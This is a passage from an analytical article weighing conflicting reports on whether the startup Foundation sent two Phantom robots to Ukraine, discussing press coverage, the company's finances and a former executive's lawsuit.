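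Maxwell was much more cautious, writing in December only that Foundation had "explored deploying unarmed robots to Ukraine". That wording could describe a full trial, a trip that stopped at the border, or a plan that came to nothing. Al-Montasaf Net, a Yemeni news site, described the robots only as machines developed for possible military use. The site's headline about the "collapse" of a war-robot company was premature, because Foundation was still trading and appointing directors a few days later.

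The missed payroll doesn't show that the trial never happened. Foundation says it sent the robots in February, six months before its first known payroll problem. At the reported price, two Phantoms cost about $300,000, which the company could presumably afford then. The serious evidence against the trial is what Craig Smith, Brave1 and LeBlanc himself said about it.

The company's finances give a reason to be sceptical of its unsupported claims. Foundation was trying to raise $500 million, and a robot tested in a war is easier to sell to investors than one tested only in a workshop. But this motive doesn't show that the claims are false, since every startup that needs money has a reason to exaggerate and some still tell the truth.

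LeBlanc's reported claims concern his dismissal, his reputation and the company's money, not Ukraine. Little can be inferred from that omission, because a wrongful termination claim doesn't require discussing a robot trial held nine months earlier. LeBlanc had also promoted the Ukraine story as eagerly as Pathak, so he would gain little by attacking it now. If the case reaches sworn testimony, however, a lawyer could ask both men where the two robots went.
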